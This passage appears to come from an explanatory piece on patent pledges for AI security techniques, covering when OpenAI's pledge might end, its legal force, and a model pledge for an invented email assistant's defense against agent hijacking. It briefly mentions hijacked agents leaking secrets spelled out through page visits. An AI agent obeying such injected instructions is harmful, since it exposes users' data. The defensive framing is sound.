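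| It sues OpenAI over an unpaid bill | Probably not, because the exception isn't limited to patent claims |
| It helps another company sue OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI sells the patent | Perhaps not |

MBHB's broadest reading is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in the same pledge that it supports others' efforts to develop AI. A court might not accept that ordinary competition counts as harm. But a small company would have to pay lawyers to make that argument, and many would settle or remove the feature first. The second row is a particular problem for security, since a tester who publishes an unfixed attack after a fair deadline may both help users and expose them to harm.

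OpenAI's patent pledge may have some legal force, though the lawyers treat it as worthless. US courts can refuse to enforce a patent if the owner misled someone into relying on its promise. In *Moderna v. Pfizer and BioNTech* (2024), the UK High Court treated Moderna's pledge not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic as consent, but held that Moderna could withdraw it for the future. A developer who relied on OpenAI's pledge might therefore have a defense for using the technique while the pledge stood, but would have no assurance that it could continue.

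### A pledge for the email assistant

If the invented company did patent its addition to the link rule, which spots secrets spelled out through page visits, it could still let other developers use the technique by promising the following:

1. Anyone may use the technique in any product, including in modified form, without paying, signing or telling the company.
2. The promise lasts as long as the patent, and the company will sell the patent only to a buyer who accepts the promise in writing.
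3. The promise ends only for a party that sues someone for using a hijacking defense, and only after 60 days' notice.
4. Competition, criticism, security testing and the publication of attacks never end it.

The first term matters most. In the earlier estimate, 20 operators would each prevent 11 hijacks a month with the technique. If eight of them needed to modify it for their own agents, and decided not to use it because the license covered only the exact version, 88 more hijacks would succeed each month. The third term lets the company use the patent against anyone who tries to stop others from defending their agents, which it couldn't do with a defensive publication alone.
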